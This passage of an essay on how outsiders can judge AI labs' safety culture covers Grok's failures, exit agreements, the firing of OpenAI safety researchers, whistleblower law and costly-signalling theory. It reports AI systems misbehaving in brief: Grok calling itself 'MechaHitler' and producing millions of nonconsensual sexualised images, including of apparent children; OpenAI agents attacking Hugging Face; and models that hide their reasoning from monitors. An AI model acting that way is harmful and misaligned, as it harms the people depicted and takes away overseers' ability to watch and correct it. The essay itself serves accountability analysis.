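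At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, another change went live. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement from xAI saying that an update had accidentally brought back old instructions. Under these instructions, Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and was supposed to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

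The failure shows that harmful instructions could still reach the public two months after xAI promised tighter control. It also casts doubt on the promised monitoring. xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of July 8, but 16 hours after the update was about 3 p.m., so Grok must have stayed online for around three hours or more after xAI noticed.

xAI's explanation reveals less than OpenAI's did. In its statement, xAI identified the lines that caused the trouble but did not say who had approved the update or whether anyone had reviewed it. The company's head of legal affairs later called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" in a letter to lawmakers, Jewish Insider reports. A careful lab and a careless one could both say that, so it does not show which kind xAI is. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from another exchange with lawmakers, contains the more useful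 question of which checks promised in May xAI had actually put in place. The July change came through a different piece of code, so xAI may have kept its promise about direct edits but left another route open. Within about a week, xAI was adjusting Grok's prompt again because its new model sometimes looked up Musk's views when users asked for its own, as Willison noted.

The failure that began in late December 2025 was different because the feature largely did what users asked. People tagged Grok under photographs of real women, and sometimes children, and told it to undress them or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised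 images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

xAI could hold permissive views about adult content and still take weapons seriously, so the images alone need not indicate a general disregard for safety. But its own usage policy prohibited pornographic likenesses of people and any sexualisation of children. Musk's explanation was that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might occasionally produce something unexpected, which the company would fix immediately. That is hard to square with an average of more than 270,000 sexualised images a day.

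Reporters found more damaging evidence inside the companies. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that it had complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone since spring 2025. In December, xAI nevertheless built the editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. Musk had meanwhile been promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Gold's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* cites a source who said that, at a meeting shortly before the scandal, Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions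 on the image generator.

These warnings were much more specific than the ones at OpenAI, because they described the harm that later occurred. But the accounts of them come mostly from former employees and unnamed sources, and xAI did not give either set of reporters its side. Safeguards also have drawbacks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that scanning images for children was feasible but would slow responses, take more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

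In January, X said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal, DW reported. Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok in private with photographs of themselves or colleagues. It still produced sexualised images, even when they warned that the person had not consented, according to *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026). Some of this may have fallen outside X's announcement, which concerned Grok's public account and places with laws against the images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI's website was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women months later, and that the company removed them after journalists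 asked about them.

The link to catastrophic risk is stronger here than in OpenAI's case because the same small group of senior staff oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced their departures around December. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the xAI team in charge of preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The reporters found this out directly, so outsiders do not have to infer it from the images. The team's size does not prove that xAI mishandled extreme risks, and the company began hiring more safety staff after the scandal.

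Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has since sued the company, claiming that it fired him in September 2025 before he could present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). This is only an allegation for now, but if a court found it true, it would be strong evidence about the company's culture.

### Which features of a failure are informative

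An ignored warning is most informative when it was specific, came before the release and reached someone who could have acted on it. Most large launches probably have a few doubters, and after a failure it is easy to find one who was right. The warnings at X, as the reporters describe them, meet these conditions much better than the testers' unease at OpenAI.

Skipped steps are useful evidence because outsiders can compare what a lab did with its own rules, without deciding what the rules should have been. In May 2025, somebody at xAI bypassed a required company review. OpenAI did not admit to skipping any step before the GPT-4o update. It had no test for sycophancy, which suggests a blind spot more than a disregard for procedure.

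A failure repeated after a promised fix can be stronger evidence than a series of unrelated failures. Two independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise an undecided outsider's belief that a lab is careless from 50% to only 59%. Suppose instead that 40% of careless labs and 10% of careful ones would repeat a failure within a year of promising to fix it. One repetition would then raise her belief from 50% to 80%. This applies only if the failures have the same cause. Grok's unauthorised prompt changes in February and May 2025 look like a repetition. The 2026 images had little to do with those changes, and count as a repetition only because they continued after X announced its restrictions.

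Outsiders can sometimes spot a repeated failure from the product alone, but they usually learn about warnings and skipped steps only if the lab or people who have worked there disclose them. The public knows about the testers' doubts because OpenAI chose to describe them, and about the warnings at X because people who had worked there talked to reporters, some anonymously for fear of retaliation.

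## What do confidentiality and secrecy keep from outsiders?

People who work at a lab have several reasons to keep quiet about what they see there. Some of this silence protects real secrets, but some mostly protects the lab from criticism, and that second kind hinders outsiders most when they try to judge the lab's safety culture.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) bars an employee from revealing confidential information, such as unreleased test results, internal messages or launch plans. Nearly every technology company uses NDAs, and a lab could hardly discuss its plans with staff who were free to take them to a rival. But NDAs usually define confidential information so broadly that it includes an engineer's objection to a launch as well as the model's design.

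A non-disparagement agreement bars someone from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and relies only on public information. Employers often ask for one when they pay severance or settle a dispute. Because it protects the company's reputation rather than confidential information, it is hard to justify at a company whose mistakes could endanger the public. If the agreement itself has to stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee doesn't criticise the company because they are content or because they signed one.

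Trade secrecy covers the techniques that give a lab an edge over its rivals, such as the architecture, or internal design, of its models. Competition is a good reason to hide these, but an architecture can also affect safety. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and OpenAI's researchers read these steps to investigate how the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A model that did more of its reasoning without writing it out would be harder to investigate, but a lab that revealed whether it was building one might give away a valuable secret. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR's staff, whom it is admitting as embedded evaluators, but makes an exception for model architectures.

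Labs also withhold information for security reasons, because it could help criminals misuse a model or help a foreign government steal one. The threat is real enough to worry legislators. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill, introduced by two senators in September 2026, that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and prevent theft of their models. Security is a good reason to hide a model's weights or a recipe for a weapon, but a lab can also call information "sensitive" when security rarely justifies hiding it, such as who overruled a warning.

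Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, so that the company can get candid advice. If a lab asks a law firm to investigate an incident, it can often keep the findings from courts and regulators. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so an official can still ask an engineer what she saw, if he knows whom to ask. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, a law firm reviewed the episode, and OpenAI published only a summary, which said that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

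Finally, employees may stay silent because they fear for their jobs, promotions or standing in a field with few employers. This fear can keep them from disclosing anything that the contracts cover, and it leaves no document for an outsider to find. Managers may cause it without meaning to.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also barred them from revealing its existence. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI was privately held, so employees could generally sell this stake only when the company arranged a sale, and company documents let OpenAI exclude former employees from these sales.

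Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, and wrote publicly that he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the agreement's terms on May 17.

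Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that let the company cancel equity. She also reported that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign. Within a week of her first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless those terms bound both sides.

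Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause. His statement that OpenAI had never used it may also be true, but a threat can silence people without being carried out. Because the terms were secret, anyone who noticed before 2024 that former OpenAI employees rarely criticised the company, and took this as a good sign, would not have known what those employees had signed.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in full. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked the labs for four commitments:

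- not to enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against employees who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

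All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes OpenAI's reply, in which the company agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. The hotline partly met the second request, but it did not give staff an independent organisation to turn to.

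On July 1, whistleblowers sent a complaint about OpenAI to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. According to the Washington Post, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive any reward for doing so. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to disclose such information, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Senator Chuck Grassley cited the complaint in a letter to the company about its non-disclosure agreements.

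Anthropic had also included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in mid-2024 after a critic raised the matter on the online forum LessWrong. He called this a routine practice that conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and said the company had been removing the terms since June 1. He also said that former employees were free to disclose that they had signed, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anthropic later wrote a similar promise into the October 2024 version of its frontier safety policy. It started removing the terms only after the scandal at OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have done so unprompted.

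### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had pressed for more caution. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that labs should preserve people's ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI.

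That summer, employees at several labs were discussing designs for models that would write down fewer of their reasoning steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to build such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel and helped write a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

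On September 1, The Information published an article claiming that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", but the company began looking for a leak. Its security staff questioned several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, the staff found Signal chats with Greenblatt set to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

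The researchers described these meetings in posts and statements. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* report these accounts.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
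| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had received access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported at once that she had opened a sensitive email by mistake |

They say that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. On October 8, they published a letter asking OpenAI to keep its promise to admit embedded evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside safety groups. They also wanted clear rules for such contacts. Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him for warning that the company was losing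 the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement, reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which makes it less clear what Wang had done wrong.

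OpenAI may have good reasons not to say more. Details could harm the researchers' privacy, weaken its position in a lawsuit or reveal the information it wanted to protect. It may also be cautious because of what happened in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company had earlier given him a warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, which made the company look worse.

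The timing supports the researchers' side, since OpenAI dismissed three prominent critics at once, soon after they had pressed it on monitoring and outside access. But OpenAI had tolerated open criticism from them before. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A leak of Astra's design would also have been serious for any lab.

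Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI may have found real violations and punished them more harshly because the three were critics. One way to check would be to see whether other employees had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs. OpenAI could check this from its own investigation, but outsiders cannot. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", while an investigator might see them as concealment. Either way, the researchers may no longer have the messages that could clear them. Outsiders could settle the main facts about the exit agreements in 2024 because former employees had kept the documents, but nobody has published comparable evidence about the dismissals.

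OpenAI's support for the letter's recommendations doesn't help much either, because the company could easily have expressed it without meaning it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 29, twenty House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of November 13 but could not compel an answer because they were in the minority. That may change in January 2027, because Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

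### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that their lab has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for "catastrophic" is the same as in the act's incident-reporting rules. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

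In the launch story, the engineer who asked for a larger test would probably have the kind of job that qualifies for protection. But she would struggle to argue that 3 hits in 50 trials showed a specific danger of mass death. She would have a better case if the vice-president had ignored a step in the lab's published policy, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own policies. Her protection would then depend partly on how precisely the lab had written that policy, since a lab that had promised only to "consider" further testing might not have violated it.

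SB 53 does not protect employees who take their concerns to a journalist or to a private evaluator such as METR. Korbak and Balesni therefore could not rely on it for their conversations with Greenblatt, though it might protect warnings they gave inside OpenAI. If an employee shows in court that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Such a lawsuit could reveal evidence that outsiders would otherwise never see.

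The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report breaches to the authorities or, in limited circumstances such as imminent danger to the public, to the press. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so some careless conduct would count as a breach. However, the directive offers little protection to employees in the United States, where most of the leading labs are based.

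No US federal law is designed for AI employees. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September he tried to pass the Act by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The Act was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

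The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the lab has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protections, consider this the bill's most important feature because many of the gravest risks from AI are not yet illegal. They also prefer its standard to California's because courts have not read it to require a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

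Even this bill would leave much of safety culture uncovered. A manager who habitually postpones tests or promotes people who never object may be careless without breaking any law or creating a danger anyone can specify. An employee who reported this would be taking a considerable risk. The gap will probably remain, because it is hard to see how a law could protect every complaint about poor judgement without also protecting ordinary disagreements between colleagues.

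### Who speaks and who stays silent

The employees who do speak are more likely than their colleagues to have savings, another job to go to, unusually strong fears about AI or a grievance against the company. Kokotajlo was willing to risk nearly $2 million, but a colleague who depended on the company for a work visa might not have been. Safety researchers also see more safety problems than other staff and may judge them by stricter standards. Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. Outsiders heard much more from some of them than from satisfied colleagues. Satisfied employees have NDAs too, so they often cannot cite internal evidence to answer a critic.

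Silence is at least as hard to interpret. Suppose that two employees at an open lab have serious concerns, and that each has a 20% chance of going public in a given year. At a frightened lab, 20 employees have such concerns, but each has only a 2% chance of going public. If they decide independently, the probability that nobody speaks is

open lab: 0.80² = 64%

frightened lab: 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

A year without complaints is therefore slightly more likely at the frightened lab, even though ten times as many people there are worried. In practice, employees do not decide independently, because one critic can encourage others and a dismissal can deter them. A burst of complaints may also mean that complaining has become safer. OpenAI's former employees could speak more freely after May 2024, so some of the criticism that followed probably concerned things they had seen much earlier.

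Employees risk less when they speak as a group. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. Wang guessed that the signatories made up about 8–10% of all staff at the leading labs. The others may have disagreed, had no opinion or been afraid to sign. It is also easier to criticise the speed of the whole industry, as the letter did, than to criticise one's own manager.

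Some important warnings never reach the public through official channels. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If accurate, this shows directly how the executives treated safety when it conflicted with speed. The lawmakers say OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from them on August 31.

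Korbak says that since the dismissals, former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, and colleagues who are not afraid would have less reason to contact him. But the dismissals could frighten staff even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because staff do not know exactly what the three did wrong either. If OpenAI's employees now criticise it less in public, outsiders will not know whether the employees have fewer concerns or are more afraid to voice them.

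## When is a safety signal credible?

A lab's claim to be careful is weak evidence, because a careless lab can make the same claim. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and sellers. By their reasoning, an action shows that a lab is careful only if a careless lab would have had to give up too much to copy it.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence worked out when a signal is credible. In his main example, some job applicants will produce 2 units of value for an employer and others only 1. Employers cannot tell them apart, but they can see how much education each applicant has. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, because studying is easier for the more productive group. Spence assumed that education teaches nothing useful at work.

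Suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. Getting that education costs a productive applicant 0.75 and a less productive one 1.5, so only the productive applicant studies to earn the extra 1. Employers are then right to treat education as a sign of productivity, and nobody has a reason to change. This works for any requirement between 1 and 2 units. If employers ask for less than 1, everyone studies, and if they ask for more than 2, nobody does, so education no longer shows who is productive.

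### Cheap talk

A press release about safety is closer to what economists call cheap talk, a message the sender loses nothing by sending or breaking, than to Spence's degree. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such a message can still be informative, but only if the sender and the receiver want roughly the same thing.

Their model can describe a lab whose carefulness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The lab knows the number. Outsiders want to estimate it correctly, but the lab wants their estimate to be 0.1 too high. It cannot credibly announce its exact number, because if outsiders believed such announcements, a lab at 0.5 would claim 0.6.

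A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose labs below 0.3 say "we have problems" and labs above 0.3 say "we are in good shape". Outsiders then estimate 0.15 for the first group and 0.65 for the second. A lab at 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, midway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Labs below 0.3 do better by admitting their problems, because 0.65 is further than 0.15 from the estimate they want.

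If the lab wants to exaggerate by *b*, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2*b*. As *b* grows, fewer labs admit to problems, and once it reaches 0.25 none do, so outsiders learn nothing. A lab that wants customers, staff and lenient regulators would probably like outsiders to think it perfectly careful, however careful it is. That incentive to exaggerate is much too strong for a general statement about safety to be informative. Rosenstock (2023) similarly argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that AI companies' ethical commitments cannot signal ethical intent unless they reliably accompany ethical behaviour.

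A lab's statements are more useful when the lab and its audience share an interest. A lab that warns its rivals about a new way to break their safeguards has little reason to lie, since a serious misuse of any model would hurt them all. Some statements also carry more risk for the lab than they appear to. OpenAI's timeline of the warnings it missed before the Hugging Face attack was only a document, but it gave critics and lawmakers material to use against the company.

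### What a signal has to cost

Suppose that outsiders' trust is worth 10 to any lab, and that they trust a lab if it performs some visible act. A lab will perform the act if it costs less than 10. So the act separates careful labs from careless ones when

cost to a careful lab < 10 < cost to a careless lab

| Cost to a careful lab | Cost to a careless lab | Who performs the act | What outsiders learn |
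|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both | Nothing |
| 6 | 6 | Both, and each gains 4 | Nothing |
| 12 | 12 | Neither | Nothing |
| 4 | 14 | Only the careful lab, which gains 6 | Which lab is which |

Expense alone therefore doesn't show that a lab is careful. A careless lab with the same budget as a careful one would also spend $50 million on a safety institute if it expected more than $50 million worth of trust in return. The informative act in the last row costs the careful lab less than the uninformative act, which costs 6.

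The difference in cost often comes from the lab's own behaviour. Suppose a lab agrees to pay a penalty of 100 if anybody finds that it skipped a required test. Careful labs make mistakes too, so a careful lab might have a 4% chance of paying and a careless lab 14%. Their expected costs are 4 and 14, as in the last row. But if outsiders caught only half as many violations, the costs would fall to 2 and 7, and the careless lab would make the same promise. A pledge that nobody can check, or that a lab can break without losing much, is close to cheap talk.

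Real signals rarely separate careful labs from careless ones completely. If every careful lab and 30% of careless labs would take an action, an outsider who thought a lab was 50% likely to be careful should raise that to 1 / (1 + 0.3) ≈ 77% after seeing the lab take it. She could learn far less from years without a catastrophe.

### Why silence is not always damning

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller's silence about quality can reveal that the quality is low. Suppose an independent organisation has scored the safeguards of five labs at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Outsiders know the five scores but not which lab got which. Each lab may keep its score secret but cannot lie about it, because anyone can check a published score with the organisation.

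If all five labs stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average score, 50, for each. The labs scoring 70 and 90 do better by publishing. The average for the other three is then 30, so the lab scoring 50 publishes too. That leaves two labs with an average of 20, and the one scoring 30 publishes. The last lab can stay silent, but everyone now knows its score is 10. Economists call this process unravelling.

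A safety signal's credibility depends on conditions that AI labs often do not meet. One is that outsiders can check the claim. If labs reported safety scores that nobody could check, a lab with a score of 10 would announce 90. Outsiders cannot check many claims about safety culture, such as a lab's assurance that its managers welcome bad news.

Outsiders also have to know that the lab has something to disclose. Suppose there are ten labs and only five of them have scores, the same five as before. The other five never had their safeguards scored but would also average 50. If the labs with 10 and 30 stay silent, outsiders see seven silent labs, with an average of

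(5 × 50 + 10 + 30) / 7 ≈ 41

The lab that scored 50 still prefers to publish, but the labs that scored 10 and 30 can now hide among the unscored labs, which have nothing to publish. Outsiders therefore think too well of the two that hide and too badly of the unscored labs. Until July 23, 2026, Anthropic was like an unscored lab, silent about its three intrusions because it had not yet looked for them. Outsiders could not have distinguished its silence from that of a lab that had looked and found something.

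Publishing may also be harmful. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that the information a developer must reveal to show it is not dangerous may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. He suggests that neutral auditors could confirm certain claims without releasing all of the evidence. He also thinks regulators could require every company to share the same information, so that none puts itself at a disadvantage by going first. Either step would make silence easier to interpret, because a lab would have fewer innocent reasons for staying silent.

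A lab's silence is most suspicious when the lab almost certainly has the information and could safely publish it. If a lab reported results from the same biology test in five system cards and left them out of the sixth, readers would have good reason to ask why. They could conclude much less from a lab's silence about its internal arguments, because hardly any company publishes those.

### Four kinds of costly signal

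In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The report is mainly for policymakers who need to judge the intentions of other countries and of AI companies. It takes four types of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek and adds its own AI examples. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts signals by when the sender incurs the cost and by whether the sender's later conduct affects that cost.

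| Type | When the sender pays | Effect of the sender's later conduct | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly committing to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | None | Building facilities for testing and evaluation |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Verifying AI systems over a long period |
| Reducible costs | At the start | It recovers some of the cost if it follows through | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

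Tying hands fits the separating condition well, because a lab that keeps its promise loses nothing by making it. But somebody has to notice a broken promise and penalise the lab. Reducible costs also favour the sincere sender. Quek compares them to packing one's bags before threatening to move out, which is wasted effort only for somebody who means to stay. A lab that invests in interpretable models may recover some of the money if it later uses them to find faults, but not if it built them for show.

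Sunk costs are less helpful. A testing facility costs a careful lab and a careless one about the same, as in the example where both pay 6. Building one can still help outsiders tell the two apart if the careful lab values trust more. For instance, a careless lab might expect to lose people's trust again within a year and so value it at only 5. It would not pay 6 for the facility, but a careful lab that valued trust at 10 would.

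With installment costs, a lab may stop paying. For example, it can invite outside verification this year and cancel the contract next year. Quek points out that a sender in this position may also need to tie its hands, perhaps by publicly promising to continue.

Most real signals combine several types of cost. In Quek's example, the United States pays a sunk cost to build a nuclear base in an ally's territory and installment costs to maintain it. A lab's test facility also needs staff and computing power every year, and the lab's spending on these is probably better evidence of its priorities than the facility's opening.

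### GPT-4's system card and Claude's delay

*Decoding Intentions* also compared two steps AI companies took to show they were responsible. OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, and Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable one.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought that researchers had received the system card well, but that it was less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Rivals had hurried to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. By waiting, they argued, Anthropic had shown that it was willing to avoid such corner-cutting. They classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost.

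They criticized OpenAI more for the consequences of ChatGPT than for the company's intentions. They acknowledged that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview", based on a model that its customers were already using widely. A careful lab could have made the same mistake. OpenAI also said at the time that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, so by its own account it had waited as well as published a document.

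Whether Anthropic's delay was a good signal depends on how much a careless lab would have lost by delaying. Careful and careless labs would have given up similar revenue, say 14. But a careful lab might also have valued avoiding a race at 10, reducing its net loss to 4, while a careless lab would have lost the full 14. On these figures, the delay distinguishes a careful lab from a careless one.

The figures have to be the ones the lab expected when it made its decision, though. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company lost the lead in consumer AI by holding Claude back. That was clear only in hindsight. OpenAI had not foreseen how popular ChatGPT would be, and if Anthropic also expected little demand for a chatbot, it would have thought it had little to lose by waiting. Outsiders also depended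 largely on Anthropic to explain why it waited, since they cannot watch a company decide not to release something.

Labs should now find it easier to estimate the cost of delaying a model's release. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a model earns most of its profit in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay matters. This applies to every lab with a leading model, but a lab with ample funds can wait more easily than one that urgently needs revenue. A delay may therefore reflect a lab's finances as well as its caution.

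### The dispute with OpenAI's leadership

Toner, one of the report's three writers, had sat since 2021 on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). A few weeks before the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he met her to discuss the report. The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) describes an email in which he told colleagues that he had reprimanded her. He complained that the report seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's, and called it dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. Toner defended the report as an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of those developing AI.

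Senior OpenAI leaders then discussed whether to remove Toner from the board. They included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, who soon afterwards joined Toner and others in dismissing Altman. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker report that Altman had tried to force Toner out by playing board members off against one another. Gwern, a writer quoted by Willison (2023), considered Toner's paper a pretext, because removing her would have given Altman a temporary majority that he could use to appoint new directors.

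The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It had also been deadlocked for months over vacant seats, so it is unclear how much the report contributed to his dismissal. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

Altman wrote in his email that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Signalling theory supports him. A director who criticises her own company risks her seat and her relations with colleagues, so readers have more reason to believe her than a rival who makes the same point. This helps explain why a chief executive would want to prevent such criticism. The head of a careful company might have been just as annoyed, so Altman's reaction is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety culture. The talks between Sutskever and others about removing Toner are somewhat more informative, because OpenAI had given its board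 the task of putting humanity's interests ahead of investors'. But the account of those talks comes from one unnamed participant.

### Signals and indices

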